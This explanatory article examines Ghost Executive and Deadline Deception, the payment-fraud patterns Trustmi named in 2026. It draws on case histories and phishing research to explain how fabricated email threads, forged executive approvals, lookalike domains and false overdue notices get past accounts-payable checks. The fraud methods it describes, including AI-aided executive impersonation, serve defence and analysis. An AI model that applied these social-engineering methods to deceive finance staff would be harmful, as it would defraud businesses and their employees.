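# Ghost Executive and Deadline Deception: the two payment fraud threats Trustmi named in July 2026

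## What Trustmi reported, and how companies approve payments

Ghost Executive and Deadline Deception are two kinds of payment fraud against businesses. Trustmi, a New York company that sells payment security software, named both in July 2026 after examining 597 attempted frauds from the first half of that year. In Ghost Executive, fraudsters fake an email conversation or document to make it look as if a senior leader has already approved a payment. In Deadline Deception, they combine false paperwork with a false payment deadline so that staff pay before checking.

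This account of Trustmi's analysis relies on an article that SecurityInfoWatch, a trade publication, ran on 30 July 2026, because no release or report from Trustmi itself has been found. The 597 attempts were up from 119 in the same months of 2025. Trustmi tracks nine attack patterns, seven of which include a fake invoice. The most common, with 193 attempts, pairs the invoice with an invented email conversation. Trustmi put about 255 attempts under Ghost Executive and about 97 under Deadline Deception, which leaves roughly 245 or more under neither name. An attempt here means an observed attack, whether or not anyone lost money, and the article gives no figure for losses.

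Trustmi was founded in 2021 and launched publicly in July 2023. *Trustmi combats B2B payment fraud with global launch* (Fernandes, 2023) described the company as Israel-based, and *Trustmi Expands AI-Driven Platform to Stop Payment Fraud Before Money Moves* (Financial IT, 2026) reports that it still does its research and development in Israel. Its co-founders include Shai Gabay, the chief executive, and Eli Ben Nun, the chief technology officer.

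Trustmi's main product connects to a customer's email, supplier records, invoices and payment systems, and labels each payment safe or unsafe before the money leaves. Nacha (2026), which writes the rules for ACH, the US network for batch transfers between bank accounts, outlines the method. The software uses past payments, correspondence, invoice patterns and the history of a supplier's bank details to work out what is normal for that supplier, then scores each new payment against that norm. Trustmi has added what it calls agents, including one that looks for anomalies in purchasing and payment and another that vets new suppliers. On 4 August, *Trustmi launches AI investigation agent for B2B fraud* (Tarre, 2026) reported on the newest, which collects evidence about a suspicious payment from several systems and arranges it in a timeline.

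Trustmi (2026), in a May press release, says it protects over $240 billion in payments a year. It also says it has helped stop more than $1 billion in fraud and $5 billion in mistaken payments, but doesn't say over what period. Nacha's *Trustmi* (2026), a promotional listing of a partner company, gives a combined figure of $6 billion for fraud and human error in 2025 alone. If both sources are counting the same money, most of it is error rather than fraud.

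### How a supplier gets paid

Both frauds exploit the routine companies use to pay their suppliers. The details vary by company, but an invented example shows the usual steps. A food wholesaler hires a contractor to repair the refrigeration in its warehouse, and the contractor bills it for $48,000. The wholesaler's accounts payable team, made up of one clerk and a few people who approve payments, is responsible for checking and paying the bill.

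The clerk first has to enter the contractor in the wholesaler's supplier file. This requires a W-9, the US tax form on which a supplier states its name and taxpayer number, and a letter from the contractor's bank confirming the account. Both arrive by email as PDFs, and the clerk copies the details into the system, largely on trust. The supplier fills in the W-9 itself, so the form alone doesn't prove who the supplier is. The bank letter often comes through the supplier too. In SecurityInfoWatch's description of a typical attack, both documents are used to support a false supplier identity.

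Some companies also run the account number through a validation service. According to Nacha's listing, traditional validation tools confirm that an account exists but cannot detect whether somebody tricked the company into paying it. This limitation matters because a fraudster's account is usually real. SecureWorld's advertisement for a webcast about an earlier Trustmi analysis of 260 attacks includes "legitimate bank accounts" among the things attackers combined.

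The clerk does this more than once per supplier, because suppliers change banks and write in to say so. Cindy Manos, chief financial officer of JLJ & Associates, a Trustmi customer, says in Trustmi's release that her firm deals with a large and constantly changing network of subcontractors and vendors. At a firm like that, a request to update an account number is ordinary.

The invoice arrives after the contractor finishes the repair. It lists the contractor's name, an invoice number, a brief description of the work, the $48,000 total, a due date thirty days away and the account to pay. The clerk can check the name and account against the supplier file, which works as long as the file is correct. To confirm that the two firms agreed on thirty days, the clerk would have to check the contract, and on a busy day will probably just accept the date on the invoice. The clerk can also see the email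 sender's display name and, with a little more effort, the address.

The clerk then matches the invoice against the purchase order, in which the wholesaler committed itself to the repair and its price, and often against a receipt, in which someone at the warehouse confirms that the contractor did the work. If all is well, the three records agree on $48,000. The comparison is more useful when different people create the records. The University of California, Santa Barbara, for instance, has an "Invoice Approver" and a separate "Receiver" in its purchasing process. The clerk trusts that the people who made the order and the receipt knew what they were recording.

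Fraud using an invented supplier can work without a purchase order because companies buy many things without one, such as legal advice or emergency repairs. For these purchases, the clerk looks for a manager's approval instead. Matching compares goods and prices but doesn't check the bank account, so a genuine $48,000 invoice with somebody else's account number on it can match perfectly.

Then someone with authority over the budget approves the payment. A payment of $48,000 may need a director's approval, while a department manager could have approved $4,800. In a company with a good approval system, the clerk sees the director's name, a date and a status, which the system recorded when someone used the director's login. In other companies, or when the system is slow and the payment seems urgent, the clerk sees a forwarded email in which the director appears to approve it. A fraudster needs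 access to the director's account to create the system record, but can simply type the forwarded email.

It is hard to say how often companies rely on the weaker kind. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI fraud fears rise as payment scams hit finance teams*, calls trust an apparent weak point in payment approval, based on a survey of 750 US finance staff by the invoice software company Yooz. In that survey, 70% either knew of an attempted payment fraud against their employer within the previous two years or couldn't rule one out, so the figure combines people who were aware of an attempt with people who were unsure.

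The last step is the payment run, in which the company pays its approved invoices in a batch, perhaps once or twice a week. The clerk prepares a list of payees and amounts, and a second person looks it over and releases it to the bank. The refrigeration repair is now one line among perhaps two hundred. Neither person is likely to open the W-9 again or ask the director about that email, because the earlier steps were meant to settle such things. The bank receives a properly authorised instruction from its own customer. If the request was a fraud, Nacha's 2026 rules call this "False Pretenses", meaning that the payer authorised the payment only because someone misrepresented their identity, their authority or who owned the account.

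### Five terms that are easy to confuse

Business email compromise (BEC) is the broad crime of taking over or imitating a business email identity to obtain a payment or information. Despite the name, the criminal doesn't have to break into anything, since a good imitation is enough. Citizens Bank's *What Treasurers Need to Know About Payment Fraud* adds that the identity is usually a senior executive's, and reports that 63% of finance teams cited BEC attempts in 2024.

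Vendor impersonation means posing as a supplier to obtain a payment or to change the account it goes to. Citizens Bank counts it as a growing subset of BEC. In the better-known executive version, the fraudster poses as a boss giving an order. A single message can involve both roles, and often does in the cases Trustmi focuses on.

A fabricated thread is an invented email conversation that a fraudster places below a message as if it were real. The fraudster only has to type it. Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, describes an example from August 2026 in which someone posing as a chief executive forwarded an invented exchange with ServiceNow, a real software company, about invoices it had supposedly sent.

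Thread hijacking requires a compromised mailbox, which the fraudster uses to join a real conversation. The earlier messages are therefore genuine, and the clerk may remember writing some of them. In a fabricated thread, the earlier messages were never sent, so nobody in the company will find them in their sent mail.

A lookalike domain is an internet address registered because it resembles a real organisation's. *Ghost Executive*, by Smarttech247, a security firm that was using Trustmi's name for the threat by 4 August, gives the examples of an address with .co instead of .com and one with an extra letter. Unlike the other four terms, this one refers only to where a message comes from. The message itself may be a plain request for money or include a fabricated thread.

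Real cases mix these methods. Eftsure's *Cyber Brief for CFOs* (2026) recounts how Surfside Beach, a town in South Carolina, lost $545,598 when a fraudster joined a real email conversation between town staff and a contractor. The fraudster wrote from a lookalike domain, with a capital "I" in place of a lowercase "l", and used a forged ACH form to replace a scheduled check with an electronic transfer to a different destination.

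### Trustmi's argument

Trustmi draws a general lesson from all this, which it had been teaching for some time before it published the two names. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Each item in a fraudulent request can look genuine when someone examines it alone.
2. Staff and software mostly do examine the items alone.
3. So a company has to check the whole payment process together.

In support of the first premise, Trustmi points out that these attacks may contain no malware or other technical trace for security software to find. Gabay said in SecurityInfoWatch that fraud now arrives with "a paper trail, an approval history and a reason not to ask questions". According to SecureWorld, 85% of the 260 attacks in the earlier analysis began with email and went undetected.

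The second premise is about how companies divide the work. Trustmi's March announcement, which Financial IT carried, says that security products concentrate on entry points such as email while finance teams rely on manual approval. Tarre adds banks as a third group and writes that in many cases all three work from separate data. Suppose the $48,000 invoice is a fake, with a forged W-9 and a fabricated thread in which the director approves it. Each check can still produce a correct finding. The email filter finds no malware. The clerk finds that the invoice matches the supplier file, since the same fraudster supplied the details for both. A validation service finds that the account exists, and the bank finds that its customer authorised the transfer.

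Someone who looked at everything together might also notice that the contractor joined the supplier file on Monday and its bill was "overdue" by Wednesday. They might see that the director who approved the repair has never exchanged an email with the firm, and that the warehouse has no record of a visit. SecurityInfoWatch reports that Trustmi wants companies to analyse identity, communications, documents, vendor records, banking information and payment behaviour together, which is close to what Trustmi's own software does.

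The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the two premises, though. A sceptic could accept both and still think that checking one item properly would be enough, for example by having the clerk phone the director. To rule that out, Trustmi also needs the premise that no single check is strong enough, which Gabay at least comes close to asserting. In a statement published by Enterprise Security Tech, he says that without "unified visibility and coordination" companies will keep facing "threats no single control can stop". Much of the case for buying a product like Trustmi's depends on that claim, since a phone call costs next to nothing. Yet Trustmi also advises companies to verify apparent executive approvals independently, which a call to the director would do.

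## Ghost Executive: faking an approval that was never given

According to Trustmi's definition, as reported by SecurityInfoWatch, a Ghost Executive fraudster either writes a senior leader into a fake email conversation or adds the leader's apparent authorisation to a fake financial document. Accounts payable staff then have less reason to question the payment because it already seems to be approved. A call to the leader would expose the fraud because the leader never gave that approval.

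In the first form, the food wholesaler's clerk might receive a $48,000 invoice from a refrigeration contractor that doesn't exist. Under the covering note is an exchange, written entirely by the fraudster and dated the week before, in which the director discusses the repair with the contractor and accepts the price. In the second form, the invoice instead has the director's signature next to an approval stamp.

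The definition requires a leader, so a fabricated thread in which the contractor and a warehouse supervisor arrange a date for the repair would not count as Ghost Executive. SecurityInfoWatch does not specify how senior the approver must be, so a department manager who can approve $4,800 is a doubtful case.

Trustmi classified roughly 255 attempts as Ghost Executive and found two common variations. Both combine what it calls "AI executive impersonation" with either a fabricated thread or a fake invoice. SecurityInfoWatch doesn't explain the phrase, which could mean an email that a language model wrote in the chief executive's style or a cloned voice on the phone.

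### Why a past approval draws fewer questions

IRONSCALES, an email security company, describes a message sent to the accounts payable address of a mid-size healthcare organisation. The sender requested $74,250 and attached an invoice and a W-9. Below the message were three earlier ones, all invented. In the oldest, a supposed billing department offered 10% off an overdue balance for prompt payment. In the next, someone who could approve payments at the organisation agreed to pay and asked for the invoice and a W-9 to be sent to accounts payable. The newest message seemed to follow that request.

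IRONSCALES points out that nobody in this conversation asks the clerk to make a decision. A more senior colleague appears to have made it already, leaving the clerk only paperwork to process.

A second message, sent to a regional group of convenience shops, fits Trustmi's definition more exactly because the false approval was attributed to the chief executive. The sender requested same-day payment of £11,400 for 72 hours of "implementation work". In the invented thread below the request, the chief executive appeared to have reviewed the details and to be forwarding the invoice for payment. IRONSCALES notes that accounts payable staff learn to ask who authorised a payment, and that the answer was already in the thread.

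If the chief executive emails the wholesaler's clerk a direct order to pay $48,000 to an unknown firm by noon, the clerk knows that obeying means skipping the usual steps. With a faked past approval, the clerk can follow the procedure exactly and still pay the fraudster. Raising a doubt is probably more awkward too, because the clerk has to suggest that the record is forged or that the boss should reconsider, rather than simply ask the boss to confirm an order.

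This explanation is plausible, but IRONSCALES inferred it from reading the emails. The company caught both emails before anyone paid, so the two cases can't show how the clerks would have reacted.

The method also has a weakness that a direct order doesn't, because a real past approval should have left earlier records to check. At the healthcare organisation, the approving reply existed in the email system only inside the message that relied on it, and the invoice number in the thread didn't match the one on the attached file. At the convenience shops, the subject line marked the message as a reply, but the mailbox contained no original message.

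### Five cases that test the definition

A payment request fits Trustmi's definition if it shows a leader's approval as already given when the leader never gave it. The verdicts below apply that definition, and Trustmi's analysts may have classified some cases differently.

Some fraudsters pose as the chief executive and order a transfer. They usually pass it off as ordinary business or as an important deal that the employee must keep secret, according to the *Email Fraud Threat Report*, a review of 2017 by the email security company Proofpoint. Criminals were still using elaborate versions of this in 2026. In *The NDA Was the Payload*, Chlumecký describes a group that posed as executives, moved conversations to WhatsApp and personal email, and forged documents for a company acquisition to set up international transfers. The group tried this on Gen, the security company where Chlumecký works,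 and the researchers there played along.

The employee receives a new instruction and has to decide whether to obey it, so this is not Ghost Executive. It could be if one of the forged acquisition papers showed an executive's signature authorising the payment, because the payment would then appear to have been approved already.

Suppose that the refrigeration contractor is real and the director did approve the repair, but a criminal has broken into the contractor's mailbox and replies to the genuine conversation with a new account number. The definition doesn't cover this case, because the approval is real and the criminal is lying only about where to send the money.

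These frauds can be very expensive. *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026), from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, recounts how an Australian construction firm paid an invoice for AU$900,000 in 2024. The invoice came from a supplier's genuine email address, but criminals had compromised the supplier's system and changed the account details. The firm's bank recovered most of the money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Foreign national sentenced to prison for million-dollar business email scheme* describes another fraud that exploited real business. In October 2020, accomplices of Abdulafeez Adebiyi gained access to emails between two companies. Adebiyi learned that one had just billed the other more than a million dollars for finished work, set up a phony email account and redirected the payments.

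An attack from a hijacked mailbox can still be Ghost Executive if the approval is fake. The $74,250 request came from the hijacked mailbox of a small European travel agency, and the approval in it was invented. A criminal could also join a real conversation and add a single fake reply from the director. That would fit the definition too, since the fake part of the conversation is the approval.

Deepfake calls, in which criminals use AI to imitate a person's voice or face, are harder to classify. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports on an indictment in New York over the theft of about $129 million. According to prosecutors, the defendants posed as a company's chief executive and emailed its accounting staff to ask for help with a confidential transaction. They then held a phone or video call in which AI mimicked the chief executive's voice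 and sometimes image. The fake chief executive referred the employee to a fake lawyer, who explained where to wire the money. These are allegations, and extradition requests for all three defendants were still pending when the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) came out in November.

A call like this delivers an order, so it falls outside the definition for the same reason as the plain email, however convincing the fake is. But Trustmi's list of variations makes this less clear. If "AI executive impersonation" includes calls, then a deepfake call that backs up a fabricated thread would count. A fake chief executive might also mention on the call that they had approved the invoice last week. That would serve the purpose Trustmi describes but take neither of the two forms, an email conversation or a document.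 It seems sensible to count it anyway, because the employee is in the same position.

A forged signature on an invoice is the easiest of the five. It matches the second form of the definition almost word for word, provided that the signature belongs to a leader of the company that is paying and that the people who release the money see it. The signature of the contractor's own director on the contractor's invoice does not approve anything at the wholesaler.

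Finally, a fraudster may trick a real executive into approving a false invoice. Ghost Executive doesn't include this, because nobody faked the approval. IBTimes UK's *I'm a CFO and Almost Fell for This Scam* (2026) describes a chief financial officer who nearly sent $10,000 to somebody posing as a vendor, but noticed that the email was fake and stopped. If the officer had approved the payment and passed it to a clerk, the clerk would have had a genuine approval for a fraudulent bill.

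If the clerk phones the director about a forged approval, the director will deny giving it and the fraud will fail. The call won't help if the director was deceived, or if the repair is real and only the account number is false, because the director will confirm the approval. Gabay's claim that no single control can stop these threats is therefore right about payment fraud as a whole, but much weaker for Ghost Executive alone.

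### How old the method is

SecurityInfoWatch reports that Trustmi identified Ghost Executive and Deadline Deception as "emerging" threats. This could mean that the techniques are new, that fraudsters have only recently combined them with other methods, that they have become more common, or only that they have new names.

Forged executive authorisation played a part in a fraud that began in 2013. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison* describes how Evaldas Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia under the same name as an Asian maker of computer hardware and opened accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. Two American internet companies then received emails, apparently from the real manufacturer, instructing them to send their payments to those accounts. Both companies regularly did multimillion-dollar business with the manufacturer and owed it money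 for real goods.

By 2015 the two companies had transferred more than $120 million. The Justice Department doesn't name them, but CyberScoop identifies them as Facebook, which lost $99 million, and Google, which lost $23 million. The manufacturer was Quanta, which built servers for both. Rimasauskas quickly moved the money on to banks in several countries, including Slovakia, Hungary and Hong Kong. Lithuanian police arrested him in March 2017. By then the authorities had recovered much of what he stole, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lithuanian Man Arrested For Theft Of Over $100 Million*. In December 2019 a judge in New York sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $49.7 million and pay about $26.5 million in restitution.

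Rimasauskas arranged for banks to receive false invoices, contracts and letters supporting the large transfers. These carried fake corporate stamps and the supposed signatures of executives at the two victim companies. The technique is the same as forging a signature on an invoice, but the forgeries were meant to convince the banks. Staff at Facebook and Google sent the money because they believed they were dealing with Quanta, so the case is mainly one of vendor impersonation. It shows that criminals were forging executive authorisation for payments by 2015, but not that they were using it to deceive accounts payable staff.

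Proofpoint's review of 2017 describes fraudulent emails with an invented history below the message, which suggests that the necessary people "have already approved the request". This nearly matches Trustmi's definition, which came more than eight years later. Proofpoint analyzed over 160 billion emails to more than 2,400 companies and found some version of the technique in 7.3% of email fraud in the last quarter of 2016 and in more than 11% a year later. Proofpoint's *Email Fraud Threat Report Q3 2017* put the share at about 9.5%.

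Those percentages probably overstate how often fraudsters faked an approval, because Proofpoint also counted messages that had only "Re:" or "Fwd:" in the subject line and no invented history. The supposed approvers were also not necessarily senior. Still, the tactic was common enough in 2016 for Proofpoint to measure it every quarter, so it was not new in 2026.

### Crimson Kingsnake

Abnormal AI's *Crimson Kingsnake*, published on 3 November 2022, is the fullest early account of fraud that combines a fake approval with a fake invoice and a false deadline. Crimson Kingsnake is the email security company's name for a criminal group that posed as lawyers and debt collectors. Abnormal's researchers corresponded with the group, so they could see what it did after a target replied.

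The group did not know who its targets did business with. It emailed a company's accounting staff in the name of a lawyer and claimed that the company owed an overdue payment, either to the lawyer's firm or to one of its clients. The lawyer and the firm were both real and could be found online. The email gave the firm's true postal address but came from a lookalike domain. Since March 2022, Abnormal had linked the group to 92 domains and found it impersonating 19 American, British and Australian law firms and debt collectors. It targeted companies in Europe, the Middle East, Australia and the United States, with no preference for any industry. Abnormal thought at least some members might live in the United Kingdom.

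Abnormal describes all 92 domains as lookalikes, but around ten on its published list resemble no firm and have generic names related to offices and iPads. Several others imitate Deloitte, which is best known as an accounting firm.

If the target answered, the group sent a PDF invoice with the firm's logo, a description of legal services, a bill number, the account to pay and the firm's real VAT number. Some invoices also listed a contact for concerns. The invoices were so detailed that Abnormal suspected the group of altering genuine ones. Abnormal also found forged email chains, which it says this type of fraudster fills with the names and addresses of the target's colleagues.

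When an employee resisted and asked what the invoice was for, the group occasionally impersonated an executive at the employee's own company. In a new email under the executive's name, the group explained the bill, often by referring to something that had supposedly happened several months before, and authorised the employee to pay. This email also came from a domain the group controlled. To hide that, the group put the executive's real email address in parentheses after the name, where a hurried reader could take it for the sender's address.

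Crimson Kingsnake closely matches Deadline Deception because it sent false invoices for debts that were never due, with subject lines that called them overdue or a final notice. It matches Ghost Executive less well, because the fake executive appeared late, in answer to a question, and gave the approval then. Mentioning events from months earlier made the bill look like old business, but the employee still saw the approval being given. The forged chains are closer to Trustmi's description of Ghost Executive.

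Abnormal doesn't report how many companies paid. As an illustration, it says that one success a day would bring the group tens of thousands of dollars.

Within two years, fraudsters were using the executive at the start of the fraud instead of the end. Abnormal AI's *Threat Actor Impersonates Executive and Uses Fabricated Email Thread* (2024) describes an email to a company's controller, the person in charge of its accounts. An executive appeared to be forwarding a message about an overdue invoice from one of the company's vendors, and the fake thread made it look as if the executive was authorising an ACH payment. The email contains both patterns, and Abnormal published its description on 6 March 2024, more than two years before Trustmi named them.

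By the summer of 2025, somebody had turned the combination into a template. *BEC Campaign Using AI Generated Fake Email Threads* (Mendahun, 2025) describes a large campaign that the email security company Mimecast found. The fake threads began with a vendor's invoice, followed by a confirmation from the chief executive and an urgent demand to the finance team. Comments in the emails' code labelled each of these parts. Fraudsters who posed as an ordinary professional services firm asked for roughly $5,000 to $10,000, and those who posed as LinkedIn asked for between $12,000 and $80,000.

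So the combination wasn't new in 2026 either, for Ghost Executive or Deadline Deception. Microsoft (2026), writing about the August campaign that impersonated ServiceNow, similarly says that impersonating executives is not new, but that AI has helped criminals improve their templates and that they now combine several techniques in one email. This describes an improvement to an existing method, which fits everything Abnormal and Mimecast had already seen.

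It is harder to tell whether the two patterns have become more frequent. SecurityInfoWatch gives no 2025 count of Ghost Executive attempts to compare with the 2026 count. It does report that Deadline Deception went from "virtually absent" in Trustmi's data in the first half of 2025 to about 97 attempts a year later. But Abnormal had seen criminals send false overdue invoices in 2022 and 2024, so the pattern existed before Trustmi saw much of it. The near absence in early 2025 may reflect which companies were Trustmi's customers, or what Trustmi's analysts were looking for.

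Proofpoint's figures can't fill the gap either, because its 11% in 2017 isn't comparable with Trustmi's share for Ghost Executive, which is more than four in ten. Proofpoint's total covers all email fraud, including schemes to steal employees' tax records, which don't involve a payment, whereas Trustmi counted only payment frauds.

The evidence clearly supports calling the threat "emerging" only in the sense that its name is new. Trustmi itself had described the idea before naming it. SecureWorld advertised a webcast about Trustmi's earlier analysis of 260 attacks, promising to explain how criminals make fraud "appear pre-approved" with methods including fabricated threads. In the March announcement carried by Financial IT, Trustmi said that 59% of attacks combined several coordinated tactics and that the attacks were designed to pass through a company's controls instead of evading them.

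### How the name spread

The name spread quickly, and its meaning changed almost immediately. On 4 August 2026, five days after SecurityInfoWatch's article, Smarttech247 published its own guide to Ghost Executive. It introduced the term with "we call this" and didn't mention Trustmi.

In Smarttech247's version of Ghost Executive, the fraudster impersonates a senior figure to authorise a fraudulent payment or reroute a real one. That figure can be a chief executive or finance director, but also a lawyer or a supplier the staff already trust. This definition covers most business email compromise. It would include Crimson Kingsnake's first emails from fake lawyers, sent before any executive appeared, and Rimasauskas's impersonation of Quanta.

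The guide covers fabricated threads and sensibly advises staff not to trust a conversation just because it looks familiar. But several of its warning signs apply to scams in which the fake executive orders the payment directly: a request for secrecy, an executive who can't take a call, and a promise to sign the paperwork afterwards. In Trustmi's version, the paperwork seems to be signed already. IRONSCALES mentions none of those three signs in its accounts of the messages to the healthcare organisation and the convenience shops, so a clerk who relied on them could have let both messages through.

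Smarttech247 also writes that Ghost Executive accounts for around 40% of payment fraud attempts "by some estimates", but names no source. The most likely source is Trustmi, which reported a similar share. If so, Smarttech247 applied the figure too broadly. Trustmi was describing faked approvals among 597 attempts it had observed itself, while Smarttech247 used the figure for a much broader kind of fraud and for payment fraud in general.

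## Deadline Deception: false paperwork with a false deadline

Deadline Deception requires false paperwork and a false deadline. SecurityInfoWatch's examples of the deadline are overdue notices, final demands and requirements to pay by the end of the day.

The definition makes more sense if it requires a deadline so close, or already past, that checking the invoice first seems to mean paying late. Requiring only a false deadline would add nothing, because almost every fake invoice has one. If a refrigeration contractor doesn't exist, the food wholesaler owes it nothing, so any due date on its invoice is false, even one a month away.

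### How a typical attack proceeds

In Trustmi's account of a typical attack, reported by SecurityInfoWatch, the fraudster first picks someone in finance or accounts payable. A clerk there handles $48,000 bills routinely and is less likely than a warehouse supervisor to ask why one came. Choosing the clerk still carries some risk for the fraudster, because the clerk knows the payment procedure best and can check the supplier file.

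Next the fraudster introduces the invented supplier, with an invoice and perhaps a W-9 or a bank letter. A full set of the usual documents helps the fraudster, because the clerk would have to ask somebody for anything missing, and that conversation might expose the fraud.

The fraudster then adds a fake executive approval or email history, which answers a question the clerk would otherwise have asked a colleague.

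The fraudster then adds urgency with phrases such as "past due" or "need today". This makes it seem risky to take time to check the documents, though it doesn't make them more convincing. The clerk can hold an ordinary invoice until the director calls back on Monday, but holding an overdue one might mean a late fee, or a contractor who won't come out when the freezers fail. Timing can add to the pressure. Clements, in *The new fraud playbook is designed to bypass controls*, writes that fraudulent requests are common on Friday afternoons, at weekends and during the school run because scrutiny is lowest then. Clements works for TransferMate, a payments company, and gives no figures for this.

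Finally, the fraudster tells the clerk to start the payment. The clerk now has a definite task, and any check would interrupt it. But a same-day demand can backfire. If the wholesaler pays its suppliers on Thursdays, paying one on a Tuesday requires an exception, and in a careful company a second person has to approve it. A more patient fraudster might attract less attention by letting the invoice go into Thursday's payment run.

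Trustmi's sequence describes what the fraudster does, and the effects on the clerk are inferred from how companies usually pay their bills. Some steps probably matter much more than others.

### Hard cases

A real supplier chasing a late invoice is not committing Deadline Deception, even if the email is rude, because the paperwork and the deadline are both true. But the reminder can still be a sign of fraud. CIPFA, a British professional body for public finance, warns that invoice fraudsters often know which suppliers an organisation uses and when it pays them. The organisation often discovers the fraud only when the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid. If the wholesaler's records show it has already paid the contractor, the clerk should find out which account the money went to before dismissing the reminder as a mistake.

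A criminal could also send a reminder about that same late invoice, attaching a copy with a different account number. Because the deadline is real, this is strictly vendor impersonation rather than Deadline Deception, although the clerk is under the same pressure. Checking the due date would only make the request look more genuine. The clerk would do better to compare the account with the details already on file, as ICAEW's *How to identify and deal with fake invoices* recommends.

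Suppose instead that someone posing as the director tells the clerk to wire $48,000 by five o'clock and attaches nothing. This request has a false deadline but no false paperwork, so it is ordinary executive impersonation. It is less clear whether a fabricated email thread with no attachment counts as paperwork. SecurityInfoWatch names invoices, W-9 forms and bank letters as supporting documents and mentions email history separately, which suggests that a thread alone wouldn't count.

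A false invoice with normal 30-day terms puts no time pressure on the clerk, who has a month to check it but less reason to, because nothing about it stands out. ICAEW's other warning signs are more useful here than signs of haste. They include an invoice that doesn't match the purchase order, delivery note or contract, and one for an amount just below an approval limit. The same invoice could become Deadline Deception later if the wholesaler hasn't paid after 30 days and the fraudster sends an overdue notice. The clerk will then find the original in the mailbox, with a date that seems to support the claim.

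The false early-payment discount is the most doubtful case. Many real suppliers offer something like 2% off for payment within ten days, which would save the wholesaler $960 on a $48,000 bill. A fraudster who makes the same offer on a fake invoice is promising a reward for paying quickly, whereas all of Trustmi's examples are demands. Still, the offer gives the clerk a false reason to hurry. It seems sensible to count it as Deadline Deception if it expires before the clerk could reasonably finish checking. The message IRONSCALES found from an invented billing department offered 10% off a balance it called overdue, so it would count either way.

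### Why urgency alone is a poor warning sign

Companies often pay late, and their real suppliers send overdue notices too. A clerk who treated every urgent request as suspicious would spend most of their time investigating honest businesses.

As an invented example, suppose the wholesaler receives 2,000 genuine payment requests and five fraudulent ones in three months. Four of the frauds use urgent language, but so do 300 of the genuine requests, because the wholesaler is often behind with its bills. If the clerk spends ten minutes checking each urgent request, the 304 checks take about 51 hours and find four frauds. The clerk still misses the fifth, which didn't use urgent language.

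The result would be very different at a company that usually paid on time, or if the clerk also looked for something else that was unusual:

| What the clerk checks (all figures invented) | Genuine requests checked | Frauds checked | Frauds among the requests checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent requests, where late invoices are common | 300 | 4 | 1 in 76 |
| Urgent requests, where late invoices are rare | 20 | 4 | 1 in 6 |
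| Urgent requests from a supplier with a new account, where late invoices are common | 12 | 4 | 1 in 4 |

In this example, about one request in 400 is fraudulent, compared with one in 76 urgent requests, so an urgent request is roughly five times as likely to be fraudulent as the average request. But a clerk who finds that 75 of every 76 urgent requests are honest will probably start to check them less carefully. Clements treats urgency as one possible indicator, along with unusual payment patterns and last-minute changes to the payee's details, which is closer to the last row of the table.

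Researchers who build phishing detectors face the same problem. *PiMRef* (2025) describes a small user test that used five genuine account-security notifications as difficult examples because their urgent tone resembles that of phishing.

### Whether urgent words and authority work

Trustmi assumes that a deadline and a boss's name make people less careful. Researchers have tested something close to this by sending employees simulated phishing emails and counting how many click. The results conflict, especially on the effect of urgency.

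De Bona and Paci (2020), in *A real world study on employees' susceptibility to phishing attacks*, tested 191 employees of an Italian company and found them more vulnerable to urgency than to authority. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, found no meaningful effect of either in a much larger study. In 2024 they sent more than 13,000 emails, based on 31 templates, to over 1,300 staff at 20 companies in one European group. About 5.1% of the emails led to an unsafe action, such as clicking the link or submitting personal information.

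Tóth and colleagues measured how strongly each feature of an email correlated with unsafe actions, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Appeals to people's helpfulness scored highest, at only 0.070, and emails that seemed to come from inside the company scored 0.060. The relationships for urgency and authority were so weak that chance alone would produce ones at least as strong more than 70% of the time.

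The researchers suggest that staff have grown used to urgent and authoritative messages. Their own training programme may have contributed, because anyone who fell for an email had to take a short course. The templates differed in subject as well as tone, which makes the effect of urgency hard to isolate. An urgent email about signing a document fooled 12.5% of its recipients, while an urgent offer of free LinkedIn courses fooled 0.9%. The researchers also applied the "authority" label broadly enough to include a DHL delivery notice, which is very different from a chief executive's approval.

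*Exploring susceptibility to phishing in the workplace* also found that people were more likely to click if an email contained authority cues. It rated nine simulated emails that went to 62,000 employees over six weeks. The number of emails matters as much here as the number of employees, and nine is very few. In *Response to a phishing attack*, Bayl-Smith, Taib and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned each participating employee of a financial institution one of five emails with different persuasion strategies, and responses varied significantly between strategies. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one email went to more gullible people, but it can't separate a strategy from the particular email that used it.

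*Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025), a questionnaire study, reports an average susceptibility of 0.695 for emails with urgency cues and 0.529 for those without. The gap is large, but the researchers tested it with Levene's test, which compares the spread of two sets of answers, not their averages. The very small p-value they report therefore doesn't show that urgency raised the average.

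Some of the disagreement may come from how well the deadline suits the person who receives it. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed AI-written phishing emails to 180 US workers, who knew the emails were simulated, and asked them what was convincing or suspicious. Of the comments about urgency, 43 were favourable and 39 unfavourable. One person wrote that a 48-hour warning "got me thinking", while another became suspicious at any sign of pressure. Two-thirds of the comments about how well an email fitted the person's own work were favourable.

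Francia and colleagues also varied how much the emails revealed about the recipient's job. When an email mentioned only the workplace, people said they would open the link 31.9% of the time. This rose to 43.0% when the language model that wrote the emails also had the person's name, role and duties, and the name of a colleague on a shared project. The researchers didn't vary urgency in the same way, so their evidence on urgency comes only from the comments.

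*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier studies that authority, urgency and financial appeals can make people more compliant, but that the effects vary between groups of people and kinds of work. An overdue notice probably works better on an accounts payable clerk than on most people, because dealing with overdue invoices is part of the job. Invoices also seem to attract clicks more generally. *To click or not to click* (Morris-Reade, 2022) reports on a test of 82,402 people by the cybersecurity company F-Secure, in which the most successful emails imitated HR announcements or asked for help with invoicing.

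### Whether hurried people judge worse

A false deadline could also work by leaving the clerk with less time and attention, whatever the clerk thinks of the wording. The laboratory evidence for this is more consistent. In doctoral research, Jones (2016) found that either time pressure or a second task involving words could make people less accurate at judging whether emails were legitimate.

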